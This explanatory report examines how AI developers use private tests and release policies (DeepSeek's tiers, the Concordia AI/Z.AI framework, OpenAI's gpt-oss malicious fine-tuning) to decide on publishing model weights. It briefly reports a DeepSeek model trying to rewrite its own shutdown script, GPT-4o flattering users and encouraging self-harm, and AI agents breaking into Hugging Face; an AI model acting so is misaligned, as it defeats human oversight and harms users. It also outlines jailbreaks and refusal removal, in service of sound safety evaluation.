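# How AI developers use private tests to decide whether to release model weights

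## What releasing a model's weights means, and what is tested first

Before an AI developer releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. The developer uses the results to help decide who may use the model and in what form. The most far-reaching option is to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

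Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models or Meta's Llama models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers the developer controls, and people can use it only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

Developers normally publish a model card, also called a system card, that summarises what they tested and what they concluded. They keep private the test questions, the full results and sometimes the score that would have counted as dangerous. A developer that misjudges a closed model can still restrict it or take it down, but it can't do either after publishing the weights, so more depends on whether the private tests were right.

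### The range of access

Developers have many options between keeping a model to themselves and giving it away. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have refined the scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a level for hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a finished model further on additional data, using the developer's servers. The table below combines these scales with two intermediate options: access for selected testers and download for approved users only.

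| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Everything |
| Selected testers | Try the model under agreed terms | Who tests, for how long, and which version |
| App or API (Midjourney v7, Claude 4) | Send requests and receive answers | The model, its filters, usage records and accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning (GPT-5) | Adapt the model with their own data | The same, and which training data to accept |
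| Gated download | Run and alter the model, if approved | Who receives the file first, and the licence |
| Open download (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Run, alter and pass on the model | The licence |

The developer's control drops unevenly from one row of the table to the next. Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer weaken a model's safeguards, but the developer can inspect the customer's data and close the account. With gated download, the developer vets each recipient, but every recipient then has a complete copy of the weights, and one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make them public.

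A licence gives a developer little control over how people use a released model. Some licences are permissive and let people use, modify and sell the model almost freely. Others add conditions. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), cites Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama and a clause in the licence of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that requires a separate agreement from large companies selling access to it. Courts have tested few of these terms, and they are unlikely to deter criminals. Such conditions are also one reason these models are usually wrongly called "open source". Lambert keeps that term for releases that include the training data and code, which most developers withhold.

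### Why publishing weights differs from every earlier step

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not withdraw. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on private machines and other sites. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody can make people who have the old file install it.

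The developer also can't see what people do with the model when they run downloaded weights on their own computers, because no usage data is sent back to the developer. By contrast, the operator of an API can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the protection of its filters. For closed models, companies run separate programs that screen requests and answers, for example for signs of work on biological weapons. These programs run on the company's servers and are not part of the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open model, but as Casper and colleagues point out, a user can switch it off. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove that too. People have already published thousands of versions of open-weight text models with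 the safeguards trained out.

Attackers can get past the safeguards of closed models too. Testers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's refusals across many topics. The companies could repair those models after hearing of the flaw. Safeguards can fail in both kinds of release, so the two differ more in what a developer can do afterwards.

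### Benefits and risks of open weights

The first argument for releasing weights is that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use. Some research also requires the weights. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, needs internal values that an API does not normally expose. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the hazards, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

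The case for releasing weights is also economic and political. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which few organisations can afford. With published weights, smaller companies can compete, universities can build on existing work, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that its maker never tuned for them. Many supporters also fear that a handful of companies will control the technology. Hospitals and banks may have a more practical reason to want published weights, since running a model on their own machines lets them keep sensitive data in-house. A researcher quoted by MIT Sloan made this point in response to the common belief that open models expose private information.

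Open models can also help defenders. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes how Hugging Face used an open model to analyse a break-in by AI agents from OpenAI in July 2026. The company turned to an open model because its questions about hacking set off the security filters of closed ones, which shows that such filters can block defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive has argued from the incident that defences which stop one attack can stop millions. A critic quoted by The Next Web called that claim overstated, and a single incident cannot settle the disagreement.

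The clearest harm from released weights so far involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the concern is more about what capable models would allow. A malicious user can remove a model's refusals and then train it for the harmful task itself, with no one monitoring. In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) note that the largest models need a lot of hardware and skill to run and fine-tune, which limits the danger to well-resourced groups. But one such group can publish its altered version for less skilled people to use. Z.AI releases open weights itself, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

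Harm can also be accidental. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its safety training without the user noticing. A flaw in a popular open model spreads to the products built on it, and a fix reaches only those who install it. Releasing weights can also put other companies' models at risk, since attackers may use an open model to search for weaknesses that a similar closed model shares.

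How serious these risks are depends on what the model can do, and the gap between open and closed models is now small. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. The center found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. A dangerous ability that appears first in a closed model may therefore be available for download within months, and the developer of the open model has to find it before releasing the weights.

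### Public benchmarks and private evaluations

Developers test for such abilities with scored sets of questions or tasks, red-teaming, and uplift studies. In red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to give harmful help. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Each developer sets its own rules for what should follow from the results.

Some of these tests are public benchmarks, which have a published method that anyone can use to compare models. Others are private evaluations, where the developer keeps the questions, full results or pass mark private. Two biology tests from 2025 show the difference. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined both in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compares the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

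The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures whether a model can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used an early version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Its new model o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress in a worrying skill. SecureBio's recommended method, published after OpenAI's report, is harder because the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The format OpenAI used was probably too easy to show the difference between them. Outsiders could discover this because SecureBio had documented its test and OpenAI had stated which format it used.

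Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" about biological weapons and specific steps toward making one. Readers can't tell from this description whether the questions test recall of textbook facts or the ability to plan a difficult experiment, which imply very different levels of danger. They also can't tell from the published score whether the questions were too easy or irrelevant, and outsiders can't rerun the test in another format.

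"Private" can refer to any of several parts of a test, and a developer may publish one and hold back another:

- **The items**, meaning the questions or tasks and their model answers.
- **The transcripts**, the record of what the model wrote or did during the test.
- **The elicitation method**, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time that testers used to bring out the model's full ability.
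- **The results**, including repeated runs and tests of earlier versions of the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks developers to disclose runs that they would otherwise leave in a drawer.
- **The pass mark**, the score at which the developer would have judged the model dangerous.

Anthropic published a threshold for each of its benchmarks but not how it would combine the scores into a verdict. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" in advance and kept them internal. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three companies' reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, and all three concerned closed models.

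### Reasons for secrecy

Developers and test designers usually defend secrecy on one of three grounds: leakage, hazard and commercial confidentiality.

Leakage happens when test questions that appear on the web end up in the training data of later models. A model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a translation benchmark, explains that researchers can sometimes detect leakage but cannot undo it. The benchmark's designers keep the questions they use for scoring private and publish a few examples. The size of the problem varies. *GIM* (2026) compared the scores of 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of one benchmark and found them almost perfectly correlated, at about 0.97. Publication had not visibly inflated any model's score, although the risk grows as a benchmark gets older.

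The risk that test questions will leak into training data is a good reason to withhold most of them. Developers could still publish the number of questions, the scoring method and the result without teaching a model the answers, and publishing a single sample question would add little risk. Secrecy also doesn't prevent the developer, which has the test, from training a model on it.

The most serious reason to keep biology and chemistry tests private is that publishing them could help someone cause harm. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous may contain useful information, and a correct answer certainly does. Transcripts can be worse, because they may record a model working through the whole problem. But a developer can remove the dangerous details and publish the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for such tests, includes a mock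 example that asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen. It blacks out the pathogen and the trait, and gives only the number and approximate length of the laboratory steps. A reader still learns what kind of task the model faced and how much detail a high-scoring answer required.

By the same standard, publishing the pass mark is not hazardous. In another invented example, the developer announces beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability, and that a higher score would call for more testing. An attacker learns nothing about weapons from the 60% figure, but readers can check whether the developer followed its own rule. A better objection is that developers weigh many results together and do not base the decision on any single number. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest publishing an indicative set of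 results that would raise concern, which the developer could later revise if it gave reasons.

Commercial confidentiality applies mainly to elicitation, because the prompts and software that get the best performance out of a model can be valuable to competitors and sometimes to attackers. A developer can reasonably withhold its exact methods, but giving no account of the effort is harder to defend, since a low score after a weak attempt is poor evidence of what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the model report. The same arrangement would work for hazardous questions. The public would have to rely on the reviewer, so the value of the review depends on how much the reviewer saw and how free it was to object.

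## The rules that turn test results into a release decision

A test score doesn't decide by itself whether a developer publishes a model. Someone has to choose which scores matter and what should follow from them, and several developers have put their rules for this in writing. The rules differ, but the decision usually goes through six steps:

1. The developer chooses the risk areas to examine, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
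2. It tests the model in each area.
3. It compares the results with a limit. The limit can be a capability threshold, meaning a fixed level of dangerous ability, or the performance of a reference model that already exists.
4. It estimates how far its safeguards would reduce the danger. What remains is the residual risk.
5. A manager or committee approves or refuses the release.
6. The developer publishes the weights, offers the model only through its own servers, or holds it back. It can also alter the model and go through the steps again.

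A mistake at one step can undo careful work at the others. A developer that leaves out a risk area won't find the dangers there, however good its other tests are. If it counts its server-side filters as a safeguard, it will underestimate the risk of publishing the weights without them. The choice of limit matters just as much, because it determines whether the developer judges a model on its own or against rival models.

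### Absolute and comparative rules

Under an absolute rule, a developer refuses to publish any model that reaches a set capability threshold, whatever other models can do. A developer that follows a comparative rule looks instead at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. It can publish a very capable model if people can already download one that is about as good.

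Suppose a model can break into a poorly defended company network without human help. A developer whose threshold is set at that ability keeps the weights private. A developer with a comparative rule publishes them if it finds that attackers can get the same help from another open model or from ordinary hacking tools.

The comparative approach has a sensible basis. In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Comparison is also easier, because a developer can give two models the same test and see which does better. To set a meaningful absolute threshold, the developer would need to know what score shows that a model could enable an amateur to build a weapon, and test scores alone don't provide that information.

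But the result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. A closed model may match the candidate's abilities, but its operator can filter requests and ban users, so a developer that compares only the two test scores will underestimate the risk the release adds. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such baselines, so a claim of low marginal risk may rest on little measurement.

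Reference models also improve, so a comparative rule permits increasingly dangerous releases. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy tries to address this by combining a comparison with fixed red lines, which are outcomes it treats as unacceptable.

### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its internal rules on its website. The company restated its commitment to open weights but also set out, for the first time, when it would not publish them. By the next day the document had disappeared from the site. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on a copy saved by social media users, reported the removal but gave no reason for it. A later report, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), treated the policy as current and did not mention the removal. Neither report establishes whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the rules or is only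 revising the text.

The policy covers four risk areas. For the first two, DeepSeek considers whether a model could carry out large-scale cyberattacks and whether it would make a chemical or biological weapon easier to design, obtain or use. The third, harmful manipulation, means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions have major consequences. The fourth, loss of control, means that humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a report for the Beijing News, lists self-replication, self-improvement, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals among the behaviours that DeepSeek places under loss of control.

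DeepSeek tests a broader set of risk areas than Concordia AI and Z.AI cover when they describe how open release adds to risk. DeepSeek includes loss of control, which Concordia AI and Z.AI leave out because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

#### Testing without the filters

In each area, DeepSeek's testers have to establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the business newspaper Yicai, that DeepSeek separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people may not tend to. This distinction is more useful for a hosted model than for an open one, since anyone with the weights can train the model to behave differently.

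DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, and approval for one does not carry over to the other. Before it publishes weights, it must repeat the tests with its server-side filters off, because people who download the model will run it without them.

The filters can change test results a lot. Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026, at DeepSeek's request. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. If DeepSeek had tested only the hosted version, it would have seen the lower figure.

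An attacker could remove a model's refusals as well as its external filters, so a test with only the filters switched off doesn't show the worst case. Concordia AI and Z.AI consider it necessary to test maliciously fine-tuned versions before an open release, and OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss. Press accounts of DeepSeek's test mention only the removal of external filters, so the test may understate what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

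#### The three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models. The comparison puts the candidate in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
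| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each risk area and ignores overall rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This makes sense because a model with an average overall score could still be the best available at hacking. An L3 rating in any one area triggers the strictest condition. If DeepSeek then withheld the weights, it could still offer the model through its API, but people who run models on their own machines would have to use an older or less capable one.

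At L2, DeepSeek must apply the safeguards in its policy and give priority to those that keep working after release. It must also consider a staged release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed report for the technology outlet Zhidongxi. Few safeguards last once people have the weights. One of the most durable is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because fine-tuning cannot simply restore knowledge that a model never acquired. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models with safeguards added after training. Even so, a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or connect the model to a search tool.

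The red-line analysis adds an absolute limit to the comparison. According to Guancha, DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five red lines, counting those for chemical and biological risks separately. To judge how close a model comes to a red line, DeepSeek's assessors consider where people will run it, who or what might cause harm with it, and which harmful acts its abilities make possible.

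At L3, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless this analysis finds a safety margin between the model's residual risk and the red line. The company only has to record the margin internally. It relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews, and has not committed to publishing the full analysis for its strongest models. Outsiders might therefore learn that DeepSeek had found a margin but not how wide it was. Without a minimum size, the assessors could also accept a smaller margin when the company was eager to release. 程, the Zhidongxi reporter, lists measuring the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

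DeepSeek explicitly requires a margin only at L3, but it also promises not to go ahead with any release whose residual risk it finds unacceptable. It can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, recently announced that they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models, 观察者网 reports.

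#### Who decides and what the public can see

An internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and L3. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, and draws them from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need.

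DeepSeek also requires the teams that run safety tests to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This helps protect the tests from commercial pressure, but it protects the final decision less, because the committee includes people from the model and product teams, who have an interest in releasing what they have built. Outside experts could balance that interest, but DeepSeek doesn't have to invite any.

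The public learns the outcome mainly from the model card, which DeepSeek promises to publish with every general-purpose model. In the card, the company must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy and name the risk areas it assessed. It must also summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give the reasons for its decision. These reasons could be useful because readers can compare them with the results.

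The card's required contents, as 程 lists them, do not include the model's tier in each area, the reference models or the size of any safety margin. Without the reference models and their scores, readers can't check whether DeepSeek put a model in the right tier. DeepSeek could add these details without publishing any dangerous test questions. The card accompanies a release, so the public might never learn that the rules had stopped a model if DeepSeek kept it entirely to itself.

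### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote their framework as a recommendation for developers in general. It applies only to open-weight models that come close to the best available in a dangerous area, which spares smaller projects the extra work. DeepSeek's tiers rank a model's ability against that of other models. The framework's three zones instead reflect how much risk would remain after all safeguards:

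- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone strips out the model's safeguards or fine-tunes it for harm. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards. The developer restricts access or widens it in stages, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering an API while it continues to assess the weights.
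- **Red:** the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

The yellow zone is hardest to handle for open models, because the controls that make its risk tolerable behind an API stop working once the developer publishes the weights. The model then relies mostly on its safety training, and the methods researchers use to measure how durable that training is can overstate it. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore want developers to report wider uncertainty for open models. They also suggest asking which form of release suits a model before asking whether to release it at all. Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights only after a period of restricted testing.

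They also argue that open models need lower capability thresholds, because publishing the weights gives every kind of user access at once. A capability level that is safe behind an API may not be safe in a model anyone can download. A developer that copies its threshold from a competitor with closed models would therefore set it too high.

The framework's thresholds also depend on how well society could withstand an attack. DeepSeek's red-line analysis leaves this out, as far as Guancha's description shows. Better cyber defences, or checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, could make the same model less dangerous than it would have been a year earlier. The level of ability that would cross a red line can therefore change even though the forbidden harm stays the same. Taking defences into account is reasonable, but it gives developers another judgement to make in their own favour. A developer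 that wants to raise its threshold should at least have to show which defence has improved.

The framework gives comparison with closed models a smaller role, using it to decide how much checking a candidate needs. A model that outperforms the best closed ones should go through the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. The developer must also repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the training data, the model's tools or the planned form of release. This would prevent a company from approving a model for its API and later publishing the weights based on the same results.

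The developer still makes the final decision. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend internal review bodies, auditors with full access to the weights, and published evaluation data and detailed model cards. They also want developers to state in the model cards whether a model reasons at length before answering, and whether the safety monitor reads all of that reasoning or only the answer. The public would learn more from these disclosures than from DeepSeek's minimum list, but the framework is voluntary, and a developer can adopt its zones without its disclosure rules.

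American companies have written their own rules, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite Meta's document as evidence that developers recognise that methods for monitoring a published model are limited. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, 刘 reports. Unlike a rule about publishing weights, a pause in training can also reduce dangers inside the company.

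### How small increases add up

Each release can look acceptable on its own while the total risk keeps growing. Concordia AI and Z.AI take this warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens.

Suppose a test measures how much a model helps with cyberattacks. The strongest open-weight model scores 40 and the best closed model scores 60. Experts set the red line at 70 because they expect unacceptable harm if anyone can download a model that scores 70 or more. Developers follow a purely comparative rule that lets them publish any model scoring at most 5 points above the strongest open one. Each new model scores the full 5 points higher and becomes the reference for the next.

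| Release | Score | Added by this release | Total rise since the start | DeepSeek's tier if the best closed model stays at 60 | DeepSeek's tier if the best closed model also gains 5 points each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5 | 5 | L2 | L2 (closed model at 60) |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 10 | L2 | L2 (65) |
| 3 | 55 | 5 | 15 | L2 | L2 (70) |
| 4 | 60 | 5 | 20 | L3 | L2 (75) |
| 5 | 65 | 5 | 25 | L3 | L2 (80) |
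| 6 | 70 | 5 | 30 | L3 | L2 (85) |

All six releases satisfy the comparative rule, and the sixth reaches the red line, although nobody approved a total rise of 30 points. After *n* releases the strongest open model scores 40 + 5*n*, so the rule will eventually permit any score. The result is the same whether one company publishes all six models or six companies publish one each.

DeepSeek's tiers would slow this down if the best closed model stayed at 60. The fourth model would reach L3, so DeepSeek would need a safety margin to publish it. The fourth model would be 10 points below the red line, the fifth 5 points below, and the sixth at the line. DeepSeek would stop after the fourth release if it required a margin of at least 10 points, or after the fifth if it accepted any margin. The policy sets no minimum margin, so outsiders couldn't predict which release would be the last.

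In reality, closed models improve too. If the best closed model gains 5 points in every round, the open candidate stays 15 points behind and never reaches L3. The safety margin requirement would then never apply, even to the sixth model. The only remaining safeguards would be DeepSeek's red-line analysis at L2 and its promise not to publish a model with unacceptable residual risk.

The boundary between L1 and L2 also moves. Suppose another company publishes a model that scores 75. A DeepSeek model that scores 72 would then fall into L1, where the policy requires no red-line analysis, even though it is already past the red line. Whether DeepSeek's general promise would stop the release depends on what DeepSeek means by residual risk. The model's total risk would be unacceptable, but it might add almost no risk beyond what the 75-point model already poses.

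With a fixed red line at 70, the developer can publish the model that scores 65 in all these cases, but not the ones that score 70 or 72. Developers could also limit the total rise, but a limit of, for instance, 20 points above the strongest open model at the start amounts to a fixed limit of 60. DeepSeek's assessors have to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each release, according to 程, so they should notice the climb, but the company would still have to set a limit to stop it. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

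One reply is that withholding a slightly more capable model prevents little harm when similar models are already available. If anyone can download a model that scores 65, withholding one that scores 70 prevents only the attacks that need the extra 5 points. Companies that wanted to use the stronger model for defence also lose it, and a rival may publish an equivalent soon afterwards. The reply is even stronger for the model that scores 72 when one scoring 75 is already available, because withholding it would deny attackers almost nothing.

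This reasoning is often right for a single release, but it assumes that equal increases in score mean equal increases in harm. Concordia AI and Z.AI ask developers to focus particularly on bottleneck abilities, those that most directly determine whether someone can cause a given harm. If the 65-point model fails at one essential stage of an attack and the 70-point model completes that stage, the 5-point difference makes the attack possible. A delay can also help even if a rival catches up, because defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses the stronger model would have found.

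The reply is weakest when it comes from the company that already makes the strongest open model. Such a company cannot say that the availability of a 65-point model is beyond its control if it published that model itself, perhaps after making the same argument at 60. Its next release will also raise the reference for everyone else. This is a reason to apply the strictest checks to models that would take the lead, as DeepSeek does by placing every such model in L2 or L3. A model in L1 cannot raise the reference, so its lighter treatment is easier to defend, even when the model is past the red line.

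## Testing the worst case before release: gpt-oss and Inkling

A developer also has to choose which version of the model to test against its limit. Developers of open-weight models have often tested only the version they were about to publish and reported how often it refused unsafe requests. Anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model, so that refusal rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

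Refusals can also hide an ability. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The model refused to answer and scored zero. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing, without teaching it any more biology, and the copy scored 62.5%, compared with about 20% for human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment and later ones, in which OpenAI also tried to make the model more capable of harm.

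*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published by Far.ai, compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, or individual weights. Removing the safeguards substantially increased the models' dangerous abilities, and the increase was greater in larger models. Testing a model only as shipped therefore understates the risk most for the largest models.

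### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. This is still the best-documented decision to release weights, because OpenAI published a research paper and a model card, and an outside reviewer published its own account.

OpenAI's staff acted as an attacker and trained gpt-oss to cause harm, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has the equipment for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. They also assumed the attacker can spend at least a million dollars on computing but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

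Such an attacker may be able to afford to train a model from scratch. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, estimated that the computing to train gpt-oss-120b cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker mainly lacks OpenAI's data and expertise.

The scenario leaves out people who alter the model with good intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the hypothetical example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could then download those weights for free.

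### Malicious fine-tuning for biology

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it to search the web while reasoning and to solve biology problems, some of them written with experts. Assembling this material took more knowledge than a novice would have. OpenAI published only an outline of the procedure and kept the altered weights private.

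The main results came from four tests. The first consists of multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up in the laboratory or from colleagues. The second consists of the long questions that the original model refused. In ProtocolQA, the model must find and correct a mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this assessment, is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote from their own work and that are not available online.

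The percentages in the table come from Wallace and colleagues. They tested o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, with web access and its refusals removed. The other open-weight models were tested without web access or malicious fine-tuning.

| | Tacit knowledge | Long questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
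| gpt-oss-120b, maliciously fine-tuned | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 63 or 80 | about 20 | 42 or 54 | 36.4 |

For two of the tests, OpenAI calculated the expert score in two ways. On the tacit knowledge test, the best fifth of individual experts reach 63%, and the experts' most common answers taken together score 80%.

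Malicious fine-tuning helped most on the long questions, where the original model had refused. It barely improved the ProtocolQA score, even though OpenAI had added training data aimed at that skill. The fine-tuned model scored clearly below o3 on both tests of laboratory procedures. The two models scored about the same on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss was one point ahead, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first.

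SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the Virology Capabilities Test, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio also tested the models on more open-ended work, such as biological design, and found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology material, a safeguard that is supposed to survive release. To see whether this had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. The two did about equally well in biology, so OpenAI could not claim that its data choices had made gpt-oss noticeably safer. Halving some of the data is a mild measure,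 though, so the result doesn't count against the stricter filtering that other researchers have tested.

### Malicious fine-tuning for cybersecurity

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model had a computer terminal with standard security tools and could search the web, except for sites that contained solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

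The training made little difference. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored higher than the original by less than the margin of error, and three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model completed any of these without help. OpenAI's two documents differ on whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues write that the models failed "unless they were given hints", but according to the model card they failed with hints too.

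Wallace and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding web access, and neither helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and the fine-tuned one didn't try to search the web 74% of the time. Its failures were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

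An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

percentage solved within *k* attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *α* adjusts for the fact that repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. Attempts are independent when *α* is 1, and each further attempt adds less as *α* falls. By this estimate the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would probably expose an intruder on a live network but, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, would be much less of an obstacle to someone searching a copy of a program's source code for flaws. The 367 figure is an extrapolation, since OpenAI normally ran 16 attempts per challenge.

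### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a third area, AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold there if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI ran its usual tests in this area but did no malicious fine-tuning.

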